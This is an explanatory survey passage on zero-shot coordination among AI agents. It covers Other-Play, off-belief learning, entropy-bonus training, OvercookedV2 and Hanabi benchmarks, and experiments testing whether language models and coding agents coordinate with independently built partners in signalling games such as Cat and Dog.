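| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

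Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points while barely lowering the self-play score. Card prediction alone raised the cross-play score slightly more, without using symmetries. In this extra task, the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. Hu and colleagues suggest that this encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards.

They also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. This time, they kept their points when they ran out of lives. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, so its good inter-seed score did little to predict how well it would play with people.

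Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is easy to write for coloured cards but much harder for a kitchen or a road junction. Cui and colleagues note that finding a game's symmetries is a hard computational problem. Forkel and colleagues say the existing method for learning them finds only approximate symmetries and may miss some.

Even with a complete list of a game's symmetries, Other-Play can produce agents whose codes are incompatible. One Other-Play agent in Hanabi used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect this code, but it also wouldn't affect one in which every colour hint means "play your first card".

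Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2021 that Other-Play can leave several equally good solutions that do not work together. Suppose two players each pull one of two levers, see the result, and then pull again. If they matched the first time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Neither rule depends on which lever is left or right, so relabelling the levers does not distinguish the rules, and both rules earn the same reward in training. But an agent that repeats will fail with one that switches. Hu and colleagues had offered a proof that no shared learning rule could do better than Other-Play, but it did not account for such ties. Treutlein and colleagues proposed adding a common rule for breaking them.

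### Off-belief learning

In 2021, some of the same researchers proposed a different remedy, off-belief learning, which controls how an agent interprets its partner's past actions and doesn't require a list of symmetries.

A guessing game shows how agents trained together can fail with outsiders. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, lose 3 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain 1 point. In self-play, the pair settles on "on means cat" or "on means dog" and scores 10. If Alice and Bob come from separate training runs that settled on opposite codes, they score −10. Showing the pet would earn 7 with any sensible partner.

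Off-belief learning trains the pair as follows:

1. The designer fixes a reference policy, usually one that acts at random.
2. When it is Bob's turn, the program works out what the pet could be if Alice had followed the reference policy. A random Alice turns the light on as often for cats as for dogs, so the odds are even.
3. The program draws a new pet from those odds, whatever the real one was, and plays on from there with the policy it is training.
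4. Bob learns from the result. Guessing after a light signal averages 0 points and declining earns 1, so he learns to decline.
5. Alice learns from what Bob will do next. The light now earns 1 point and showing the pet earns 7, so she shows it.

No code can form, because the third step breaks the link between the signal and the pet before Bob gets his reward. Even if Alice has turned the light on for every cat so far, Bob earns nothing by noticing. Separate runs that start from the same reference policy therefore arrive at the same answer. (Language models, which get no such training, often pick one of the two light codes and call it natural, as Hayler and colleagues found.)

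An agent that treats every hint as random would waste a lot of information in Hanabi, so researchers repeat the procedure in levels, using the policy from each level as the reference for the next. A first-level player takes hints literally but tends to give them about cards that are worth playing. A second-level player can infer from this that a hinted card is probably playable. Agents from every training run can draw the same inference because they all started from the same random player.

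This works very well in Hanabi. In Chirra and colleagues' tests, the original four-level agents scored 24.12 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play with agents trained from different seeds. However, training is slow and needs a simulator that can restart the game from invented situations. One six-level run took Forkel and colleagues more than 240 hours, compared with a little over 40 for ordinary training.

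The method also rules out useful conventions that form during play, because it fixes how an agent interprets its partner before they meet. A person would catch on after a partner had used the light the same way ten times in a row. A first-level agent would still treat the eleventh signal as random, and a higher-level agent would interpret it as if an agent one level below had sent it.

### Training agents to stay unpredictable

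Forkel and colleagues found that a setting already present in ordinary training programs closes most of the gap. These programs usually give an agent a small bonus for varying its actions, so that it keeps trying alternatives, and the programmer chooses how heavily to weight that bonus. The bonus depends on *entropy*, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each action. Entropy is zero for an agent that always takes the same action and highest for one that chooses evenly among all its options.

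In the three-action game, a heavy weight stops the copies from drifting far towards the first or second action. As long as they choose those two about equally often, the third action remains the best. Forkel and colleagues found that the runs still split between the first two actions with a weight of 1.0 or less, but all of them settled on the third with 1.2 or more. An agent trained this way still acts partly at random, so after training the researchers made it always take its most probable action.

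They also proved that every game of this kind has a weight above which training ends in the same policy wherever it starts, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. The proof covers an idealised form of training that uses a separate number for every action in every possible history and takes exact, infinitely small steps. They first claimed the result for ordinary noisy training too, but withdrew that part after finding a mistake, so the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

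| Hanabi players | Self-play, low weight | Cross-play, low weight | Self-play, high weight | Cross-play, high weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low entropy weight is 0.01 and the high one is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. With four or five players, agents trained in separate runs at the low weight almost completely fail to cooperate with each other. At the high weight, they cooperate nearly as well with each other as with their own copies, and in the two-player game they outperform off-belief learning. Researchers had built a series of specialised methods to close this gap, which in Hanabi at least came largely from the low entropy weight. However, the high-entropy agents still do poorly with outside Hanabi bots.

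The method breaks down when the best safe choice depends on a reliable partner. Suppose Alice loses 8 points for showing Bob the pet. If Bob then guesses correctly, the pair earns 2 points, which is better than the 1 point for ending the game. But if Bob guesses correctly with probability *p*, showing him the pet is worth 10(2*p* − 1) − 8 points, which exceeds 1 only if *p* is above 0.95. Bob is less accurate than that when he has to stay unpredictable, so Alice learns to end the game. At a lower weight, she learns to use the light and the arbitrary codes return, so no weight leads her to show Bob the pet.

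Similarly, in Yokai, a cooperative card game that tests memory, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at weights so high that the agents could no longer learn to play.

### Incompatible conventions and unfamiliar situations

Even when codes play no part, a self-play agent can fail with a stranger because it meets situations that never came up in training. Two copies that always take the same route around a kitchen never see a plate left on the wrong counter or a partner standing in front of the stove. A stranger may cause either within seconds, and the agent has had no chance to learn what to do. This cannot happen in the lever game, which has only one situation.

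The two causes need different remedies. If an agent fails because situations are unfamiliar, training it in a wider range of situations should be enough, even if its only partner is still a copy of itself. But more varied training with copies won't make two agents' codes agree if they have learned opposite ones.

*OvercookedV2* (2025) uses this difference to examine Overcooked, a video game about cooking in a shared kitchen and one of the most popular tests of zero-shot coordination. During self-play training, the researchers included situations that an unknown partner might create, a technique they call state augmentation. Agents trained separately with this technique cooperated successfully, so most of the failure in the original game came from unfamiliar situations. Much of the work that used Overcooked to study conventions therefore probably measured something else.

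They then built a harder version, also called OvercookedV2, in which the cooks see only part of the kitchen, know different things and start from random positions. In the layout called Demo Cook Simple, only one cook sees the recipe. The other has to infer it from the first cook's actions, particularly which ingredients it carries and puts in the pot, according to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). In the "test-time" layouts, the cooks must settle on a convention during the game. The table gives self-play scores followed by inter-seed cross-play scores, as reprinted by Chirra and colleagues. Cooks lose points for wrong deliveries, so scores can be negative.

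| Layout | Self-play training | With state augmentation | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 |
| Test-time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 |

In Demo Cook Simple, state augmentation cuts the gap from 136 points to 58, so unfamiliar situations seem to explain more than half of it. This estimate is rough because scores vary widely between pairs, with standard deviations of 50 or more in cross-play. State augmentation gives an agent wider experience, but the agent does not learn from it which convention its partner will choose. The technique helps much less in the other layouts, where both test-time scores stay below zero.

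Other-Play does little better. In these layouts, it swaps the labels of the two recipe ingredients separately for each cook. That prevents a code such as "standing on the left means onions", but a cook could still signal with the ingredient the recipe needs or with the one it doesn't, since both conventions still work after the swap. None of the three methods performs well with unfamiliar partners there, although coding agents have since scored well in all the layouts.

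Agents can learn incompatible conventions even when no information is hidden. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) placed four agents in the centre of a small grid, in full view of one another, and rewarded them for reaching four different goals. Agents trained with independent PPO scored 990 with their training partners (self-play) but 77 with agents from other training runs (cross-play). There are 24 equally good ways to assign the agents to the goals, and the agents in each run had learned their own. Training with more varied partners raised the cross-play score to 957.

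An entropy bonus may address both causes at once. It discourages arbitrary codes, and it also leads agents into more situations by making them act at random more often. Forkel and colleagues found that very high weights on the bonus also improved cross-play in the original Overcooked, where the wider experience may have mattered more than the loss of codes.

### A driving study and a crowded kitchen

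Self-play does not always produce private conventions that make agents fail with outsiders. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate training made driving programs crash into each other, and found no such effect. They first trained a program to imitate human drivers in one city, such as Boston. They then let copies of it practise together in a simulation built from the map of another city, such as Singapore. The program earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. It was also penalised for moving away from the human-like driving it had started with.

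The researchers ran this training five times and paired the resulting drivers. For the transfer from Boston to Singapore, they compared success rates in self-play and cross-play at 19 stages of training. The rates never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points, and both were 94.3% at the stage with the highest success. Tests in Boston and Pittsburgh gave similar results.

Wang and colleagues credit the human driving data, which gave all five runs the same starting habits, and the penalty that kept them close to those habits. This explanation is good, but it also means the five drivers were hardly strangers. In another test, one trained car drove among cars that replayed recorded human journeys, and its success rate fell. The researchers suggest that the car had learned to rely on other cars cooperating when it merged or gave way. But replayed cars cannot brake for other cars, so the test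 does not show how the program would perform among real drivers, who can.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, report the opposite result. They trained pairs of agents in Cramped Room, a small kitchen from the original Overcooked, using MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. The agents scored 18.49 in self-play but 2.99 with ten held-out partners. Before any training, the same networks scored about 12.8 with those partners, so training made them worse at working with unfamiliar partners.

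Training lowered scores most with two scripted partners that could do all the cooking themselves. These partners averaged about 63 points with an untrained cook but only 11 with a trained one. Across all ten held-out partners, the trained cooks spent 28% of the time colliding with their partner or blocking its way, up from about 10% before training.

Luo and Li blame rigid conventions about who moves where. The collisions fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that a cook trained to use the pot stands in front of it and, in a tiny kitchen, blocks anyone else who wants to cook. *OvercookedV2* also found that unfamiliar situations cause most failures in the original game, which counts against blaming conventions alone. The training was also short, and the MAPPO pairs delivered at least one soup in only 47% of their self-play games, so the result may not hold for fully trained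 cooks.

Luo and Li compare MAPPO with Disco103, a computer-discovered learning rule that they believe keeps agents more adaptable. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with the held-out partners, over three times as much as those trained with MAPPO. But they scored only 2.81 in self-play and, like the MAPPO agents, did worse with the held-out partners than they had before training. They had barely learned to cook, which probably kept them out of their partners' way.

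One difference between the two tasks is how much the agents have to settle among themselves. Drivers could in principle keep to either side of the road, but in this study the map fixed the direction of traffic, and lanes separated many of the cars. Cramped Room has no lanes, so two cooks who want the same spot have to work out who goes first, and either order works equally well. A wrong guess also does more harm there, because one badly placed cook can hold up the whole kitchen.

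But the task can't be the whole explanation, because agents playing Hanabi with strangers went from 15 points to 24 when one training setting changed. Human data also steered all the drivers towards the same habits, and the cooks had no such data. Wang and colleagues trained other drivers on the Singapore map without human data, and they reached their destinations 99% of the time in self-play. Pairing drivers from separate runs of that training would show whether the road alone is enough to keep their habits compatible.

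## Coordinating through shared background knowledge: language models without prior agreement

The simulated drivers in the last section coordinated because they had all started from the same human habits. Such habits also let strangers act together without practice or prior agreement, because each can often guess what the other will find obvious. Language models may be able to do the same, unlike agents trained from scratch, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

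### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. He told the Richmond Fed in an interview that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. Any place and time would work, as long as both people chose the same ones. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A *focal point* is an option, like this one, that strangers tend to pick because it stands out to all of them.

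Focal points can help partners coordinate before any convention exists. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in treating a convention as self-sustaining. Once everyone in a country drives on the left, for example, each driver has a good reason to continue. The two strangers in New York have no such regularity to follow, so they need some other reason to expect each other to make the same choice.

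An option has to stand out to both players. Someone who always meets friends at a particular bar should still go to Grand Central to meet a stranger who has never heard of the bar. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) states this formally. If two options are equally good and each player finds a different one more prominent, the players have no common focal point, however carefully they reason. The structure of a game can sometimes help players with different backgrounds, as when one option is unlike all the others. The 0.9-point lever stood out from the nine identical ones to anyone who looked at the payoffs.

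Focal points are also less reliable than the New York story suggests. When Schelling asked 44 people to name "heads" or "tails" and try to match a partner, 31 chose heads. Two of the 44 picked at random would match 57% of the time, only a little more often than if they had tossed coins.

### What stands out to a language model

Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 language models with people, using multiple-choice questions from a 2010 study of around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In three versions of the instructions, people chose an answer ("pick"), guessed what a random partner had chosen ("guess"), or tried to match a partner who was trying to match them ("coordinate"). The score is the chance that two randomly drawn answers agree, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. Schelling's heads-or-tails players would score 1.15.

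The models agreed with one another more than people did under "pick". People choose by personal taste when nobody asks them to match, while the models gave similar answers anyway. The models' lead shrank under the other two instructions. They stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones. On those, the models favoured middle options, while people used a wider range of cues, including cultural ones.

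More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list. Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the list, so a partner could easily have seen a different option first. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, raising their scores to or above the human scores in both sets. Aharon and colleagues note that this shows agreement with particular groups of people at a particular time, not with people in general.

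### When the payoffs point to one answer

Language models can coordinate without cultural knowledge if the task itself favours one choice. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with simulated robots on a 20-by-20 grid. Two to six robots each had to reach a different goal, with the last one arriving as early as possible. Each robot had its own copy of the same language model. The copies ranked the goals and exchanged rankings once. If two or more robots chose the same goal, each copy separately decided which robot should have it.

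Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from the contested goal and 5 from its second choice, while robot 2 is 4 steps from the contested goal and 8 from its second choice. The team finishes in 8 steps if robot 1 gets the contested goal, but in 5 if robot 2 does, so both copies should name robot 2 even though robot 1 is closer.

The trials produced 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two robots. With five of the seven models, the robots agreed on more than 90% of conflicts at the first attempt, and the rate was 99.0% with the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. It was only 61% and 71% with two small Llama models, not far above the 50% that two robots would reach by guessing. A fixed rule of giving the goal to the lowest-numbered robot guarantees agreement but often sends the wrong robot, and the robots finished sooner on average with every model than under that rule.

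These were easy conditions for agreement. Each copy's prompt listed the payoffs and described the others as identical models. Sinishaw and colleagues did not mix different models, but two different models should also have little trouble agreeing here if both can compare 5 with 8.

### The Cat and Dog game

The payoffs don't help in the same way in Cat and Dog, the guessing game from the last section with slightly different numbers. Alice can still signal with the light without losing points, or end the game and gain 1 point, but she now loses 5 points if she removes the wall between them to show Bob the animal. Bob still gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, and he gains half a point if he declines to guess. Removing the wall therefore earns a net 5 points with any sensible partner.

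Using the light earns 10 if Bob reads it the way Alice means it and −10 if he reads it the other way. If the chance that he shares her convention is *p*, and he always guesses, the light is worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. "Light on means cat" may seem slightly more natural than the opposite, but a slight preference is not enough. Even a code as popular as "heads" was with Schelling's players, at about 70%, would earn only 4.1 points on average.

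Once Alice has used the light, Bob should guess if *p* is above 0.525, because the alternative is worth half a point. This threshold is lower than Alice's, so for some values of *p* Bob is right to guess even though Alice was wrong to use the light.

### Opposite codes, each called natural

Hayler and colleagues gave language models nine small games of this kind. Some, such as Cat and Dog, are about the meaning of a signal. In others, players have to choose the same lever or the same cell in a table, or settle who goes first through a narrow tunnel. The researchers explained cross-play in the instructions and asked the models to score highly in it. The five models that wrote programs were GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, all from late 2025. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also played all nine games as text agents, and a wider range of models played Cat and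 Dog this way.

Text agents using different models scored well below 5 in Cat and Dog. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then chose "on" to mean cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog, which it called "the natural convention" because a light is an active warning. Its written reasoning did not mention the option of declining to guess.

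Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking had a more basic problem. As Alice, they turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light carried no information. Two copies of Grok averaged −0.75 over 100 games together. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall as Alice and, as Bob, declined to guess when they saw only a light, which is the safe way to play with a stranger.

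The same models behaved differently when Hayler and colleagues changed only the game's description. With a red and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", GPT models removed the wall more often, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it for 1 point. Two assistants that read the same website in different languages could therefore behave differently for no good reason.

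Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A consistent player could use this by asking itself how it would read the light. But when GPT-5.2 was told this, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of the animal. It acted as if its copy would understand the signal, but it had no consistent code. Gemini 3 Pro did have one, and its copies coordinated well without being told about their partner.

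### Capability and reasoning effort

The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger model, or the same model given more time to reason, is more likely to see the problem. GPT-5 mini scored 3.23 in Cat and Dog at low reasoning effort but 0.86 at high effort, because at high effort it more often invented a convention and assumed that its partner would follow it. Grok 4.1 Fast scored between −0.75 and 1.20 with no clear trend.

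Newer models did better at higher effort, but their rates at low effort differed widely. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort and did so 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. A good score in mathematics or programming is evidently a poor predictor of whether a model will notice that it has no agreement with its partner.

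### How labels help and mislead

Programs written by the models in one pass did even worse than the text agents. In Cat and Dog, they averaged 9.75 points in self-play but −0.51 with programs by other models. Many relied on ordering. Some listed "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", then paired the lists in order, so "on" meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

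But ordering can work very well. In a game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses action A, B or C. Action B safely earns 8 points. The player can instead use A to signal one card and C to signal the other, which earns 10 if the partner reads the signal correctly. Nearly all the programs independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 points. A method that ignores labels, such as Other-Play, would have earned only 8.

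In the original Tiny Hanabi, the payoffs favour the opposite arrangement, with A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some models followed the payoffs and others the alphabet, and the cross-model average fell to 6.48. Hayler and colleagues then built a game that isolates this conflict. One lever has a slightly higher payoff than the others, at 1.01, and another has a big red arrow on it. Either cue would be a good focal point alone. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Adding a cue can therefore make coordination harder if it gives players a second obvious answer.

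Text agents did best where a hint resembled its meaning. In the Hint–Guess game, one player shows a card from her own hand to tell her partner which card in his hand is the target. People show a card that matches the target if they can. If she could have matched one of his cards but shows a card that matches none of them, he can infer that the target is a different card. Text agents used this reasoning and scored as well as people. The programs mostly sorted the cards or counted positions instead.

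### Agreeing on principles in advance

Developers who cannot settle every signal in advance might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues call this a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text of general principles that all the developers put in their agents' instructions. Under their handwritten version, an agent should avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, using the test of interchangeable signals and roles described earlier. The text mentions no particular game, and it serves the same purpose as a shared learning rule does for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

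The table shows how two copies of a model did as text agents with and without the handwritten principles. A failure is a score at or below a threshold set for each game.

| Game and model | Score without | Failures without | Score with | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 53% | 5.00 | 0% |
| Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 9% | 5.00 | 0% |
| Ten-round signalling, Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 4% | 50.00 | 0% |
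| Ten-round signalling, GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 16% | 50.00 | 0% |
| Brittle Bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | 14% | −15.86 | 30% |
| Brittle Bridge, GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | 10% | −13.72 | 10% |

In Cat and Dog, the principles worked perfectly, even between different models. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination, with five games each. The average score was 3.3 points without the principles and exactly 5 with them. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games raised the average to 4.3, but with so few games, the difference from 3.3 could easily be chance. The game is made easier by the fact that only Alice needs the principles, since any partner can see the animal if she removes the wall.

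Following the principles lowered scores in the ten-round game, which repeats Cat and Dog with levers instead of animals so that players can learn what a signal means. If the first guess is wrong, they lose 10 points, but they can still finish with 80 by keeping to the same code afterwards. Agents following the principles gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and finished with 50. For Grok, this eliminated a 4% failure rate but lowered the average score by nearly 46 points. Like off-belief learning, the principles prohibit arbitrary conventions even when the players have time to establish one.

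In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, with a penalty of 1,000 points. Someone has to go first, and it doesn't matter who. The principles stopped Grok's agents from rushing onto the bridge together, which greatly improved their average score, but more games ended in deadlock, with each agent waiting for the other. Hayler and colleagues consider such caution better than relying on a brittle code. That is reasonable when a failure is catastrophic, as on the bridge, but much less reasonable in the ten-round game.

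They also had a language model evolve a set of principles by proposing versions and keeping those that improved cross-play in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The evolved text is about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one and recommends actions that would still make sense under several interpretations a partner might plausibly have. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent more than the handwritten text did, but the gains for other models were modest. Neither text helped text agents in a small version of Hanabi.

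### Coding agents

Chirra and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Hayler's, reported much better results at the end of November 2026. They let newer models test and revise their programs. The main models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each working through its company's own coding tool.

Chirra and colleagues ran each model six times as a coding agent. Each run lasted up to two hours and started with only a description of the game and a template for the program. The agent could run its drafts, but it could not see the game's source code, search the internet or look at what other runs had produced. The researchers told it to write a program that would work with independently written partners, and warned that the program with the highest self-play score might not be the best. They worded the instructions differently for each run so that identical prompts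 could not produce agreement. They then paired the finished programs, which played without any further help from the model.

A coding agent can partly get around the limits of self-play. According to its notes, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own alternative partners and tested drafts with them.

The table compares cross-play scores in OvercookedV2, the cooking game with hidden recipes. For the two coding agents, the first number is the self-play score and the second is the score when paired with programs from other runs of the same model.

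| Layout | Best earlier method, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded Simple | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Ring | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

The choice in the "grounded" layouts is almost the same as in Cat and Dog. A cook who knows the recipe can signal it through an arbitrary behaviour, or press a button that displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. Earlier methods had nearly failed in the "test-time" layouts, where the cooks can work out a code by seeing which deliveries earn points. The programs adapted during play, and some could detect when a partner had departed from a code and start a new one.

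In the easiest version of Yokai, the cooperative memory game, the best earlier cross-play score was Other-Play's 4.8 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0. In a harder version, where players have to remember the cards they have seen, earlier methods scored almost nothing. Fable scored 6.9 and Astra 6.5, while human pairs averaged 5.7 over only 25 games. With sixteen cards instead of nine, both models scored 8.0 and the earlier method scored 0.

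Programs written by different companies' models also worked together. In every tested version of both games, cross-model pairs scored higher than the best earlier method did when its separate runs were paired with each other. Astra and Fable made the strongest pair. Some pairs still scored noticeably lower than each program did with a copy of itself.

### Why the two sets of results differ

While Hayler and colleagues' programs failed in very simple games, Chirra and colleagues' programs succeeded in a crowded kitchen with hidden recipes. Better models explain a good part of the difference. When Chirra and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write each program in one pass, as in the earlier study, its programs still beat the strongest reinforcement learning method in nine of ten settings.

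Revising the programs explains another part of the result. The table shows cross-play scores for three models of differing strength, using programs written in one pass and programs revised over two hours of trial runs.

| Setting | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time Simple, one pass | 26 | 69 | 119 |
| Test-time Simple, revised | 8 | 155 | 155 |
| Yokai with nine cards, one pass | 0.3 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
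| Yokai with nine cards, revised | 0.7 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Revision beat one-pass writing in 25 of 30 comparisons. The benefit came from running drafts and seeing what went wrong. The coding tool alone did not help much, since the first draft submitted for testing beat the one-pass program only 8 times. The weakest model, Luna, gained a great deal in some settings, going from 7 points to 110 in Demo Cook Wide, but little or nothing in others, including the two in the table.

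The tasks also differ, which may matter more than it seems. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well as a coding agent, but as a text agent it removed the wall in Cat and Dog at most 11% of the time. Cooks who misread a signal in a kitchen lose one delivery and can recover by watching each other, whereas one signal decides the game in Cat and Dog. Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on the nine small games, so it is unclear whether a program revised for two hours would remove the wall. A strong coding agent probably would if it were shown the payoffs and told to suit strangers. But most language-model agents are more like text agents, choosing one step at a time, so the text agents' poor results still apply to them.

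### Hanabi with written conventions

Language models can play Hanabi directly, with respectable but not excellent results. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as text agents. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, though the scoring was more generous than usual because models kept their points when they ran out of lives. Given the same instructions, the models played in different styles. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives, while Grok 3 Mini rarely lost any.

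Ramesh and colleagues also put one Grok 3 Mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents. On its own, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. If the two models had relied on incompatible private codes, the mixed teams should have scored lower than either did alone. The models apparently interpreted hints in roughly the same way, but the evidence comes from only one pairing of two older models. In Hayler and colleagues' small version of Hanabi, however, most failures came from mismatched conventions. Often the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card would eventually be playable, but the player giving the hint did not.

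Human players avoid this by agreeing on conventions before they start. The H-group, a community of Hanabi players, publishes a detailed set. Under these conventions, players discard their oldest unhinted card by default and hint only at cards that will be useful. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the first level of the written conventions, with worked examples. They then paired the resulting programs with the Will-Hanabi bot, a player-written program that follows the same conventions, and with bots trained on records of human games.

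| Player | Programs from other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid guided by Fable | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |
| Hybrid guided by Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

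The conventions raised Fable's score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot score together. They did not raise its score with the bots trained on human games, which may play by other conventions. A written convention helps with partners who follow it, so the agent needs a way to tell whether a partner does.

The models could already describe most of these conventions. In a quiz, Fable earned 86% of the marks for describing them and 69% for applying them to examples. Yet it gained more than five points when the instructions supplied the conventions and said that partners would follow them. Some of that gain surely came from having the details at hand, but knowing a convention is also of little use without knowing whether the partner is following it.

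Some conventions are also too strange to guess. In a move called a finesse, a player hints at a card that cannot be played yet. The next player infers that she must be holding the card that has to come first, and plays it without having received a hint about it. Without the written conventions, GPT-6 Astra's programs almost never attempted a finesse in three-player games and never completed one. With the conventions, the programs completed a finesse in 32% of opportunities, compared with 48% for the Will-Hanabi bot.

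Weaker models had more trouble turning the written conventions into working programs. Claude Sonnet 5's score with the Will-Hanabi bot rose from 6.02 to 12.79, but its self-play score fell from 16.80 to 11.47. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs hardly worked, and its self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54.

### Teaching a neural network the conventions

Even the best coding agents scored several points below specialised reinforcement learning agents when each played with its own kind. Chirra and colleagues think that it is hard to write code that keeps track of what a long series of hints implies. A neural network with a memory can learn this from billions of moves, but it cannot read a page of conventions. Their hybrid method therefore trains a network in self-play while nudging it to act like the coding agent's program. The training minimises

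*L*(self-play) + λ · *L*(imitation), where *L*(imitation) = −average of log π(*a* | history)

The first term is the usual self-play objective, written as a loss. In the second, *a* is the action the program would have taken, and π(*a* | history) is the probability the network gives it. This term is small when that probability is high. The weight λ was 0.2, low enough for the network to depart from the program where a different action worked better. Chirra and colleagues also used the high entropy bonus that had made separate training runs compatible.

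The hybrids scored about 24 points with networks from other runs, as good as the specialised agents. They scored slightly more with the Will-Hanabi bot than it scores with a copy of itself. The hybrids got their conventions from the program and learned to use them skilfully through practice.

### Is shared training a form of prior agreement?

An obvious objection is that these partners are not strangers. Two runs of Claude Fable 5.1 use the same model, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. Robot soccer entrants who had all built on the agent2d code were in a similar position. The rules proposed for zero-shot coordination in 2021 let designers share ideas but not parameters, and two runs of one model share all their parameters.

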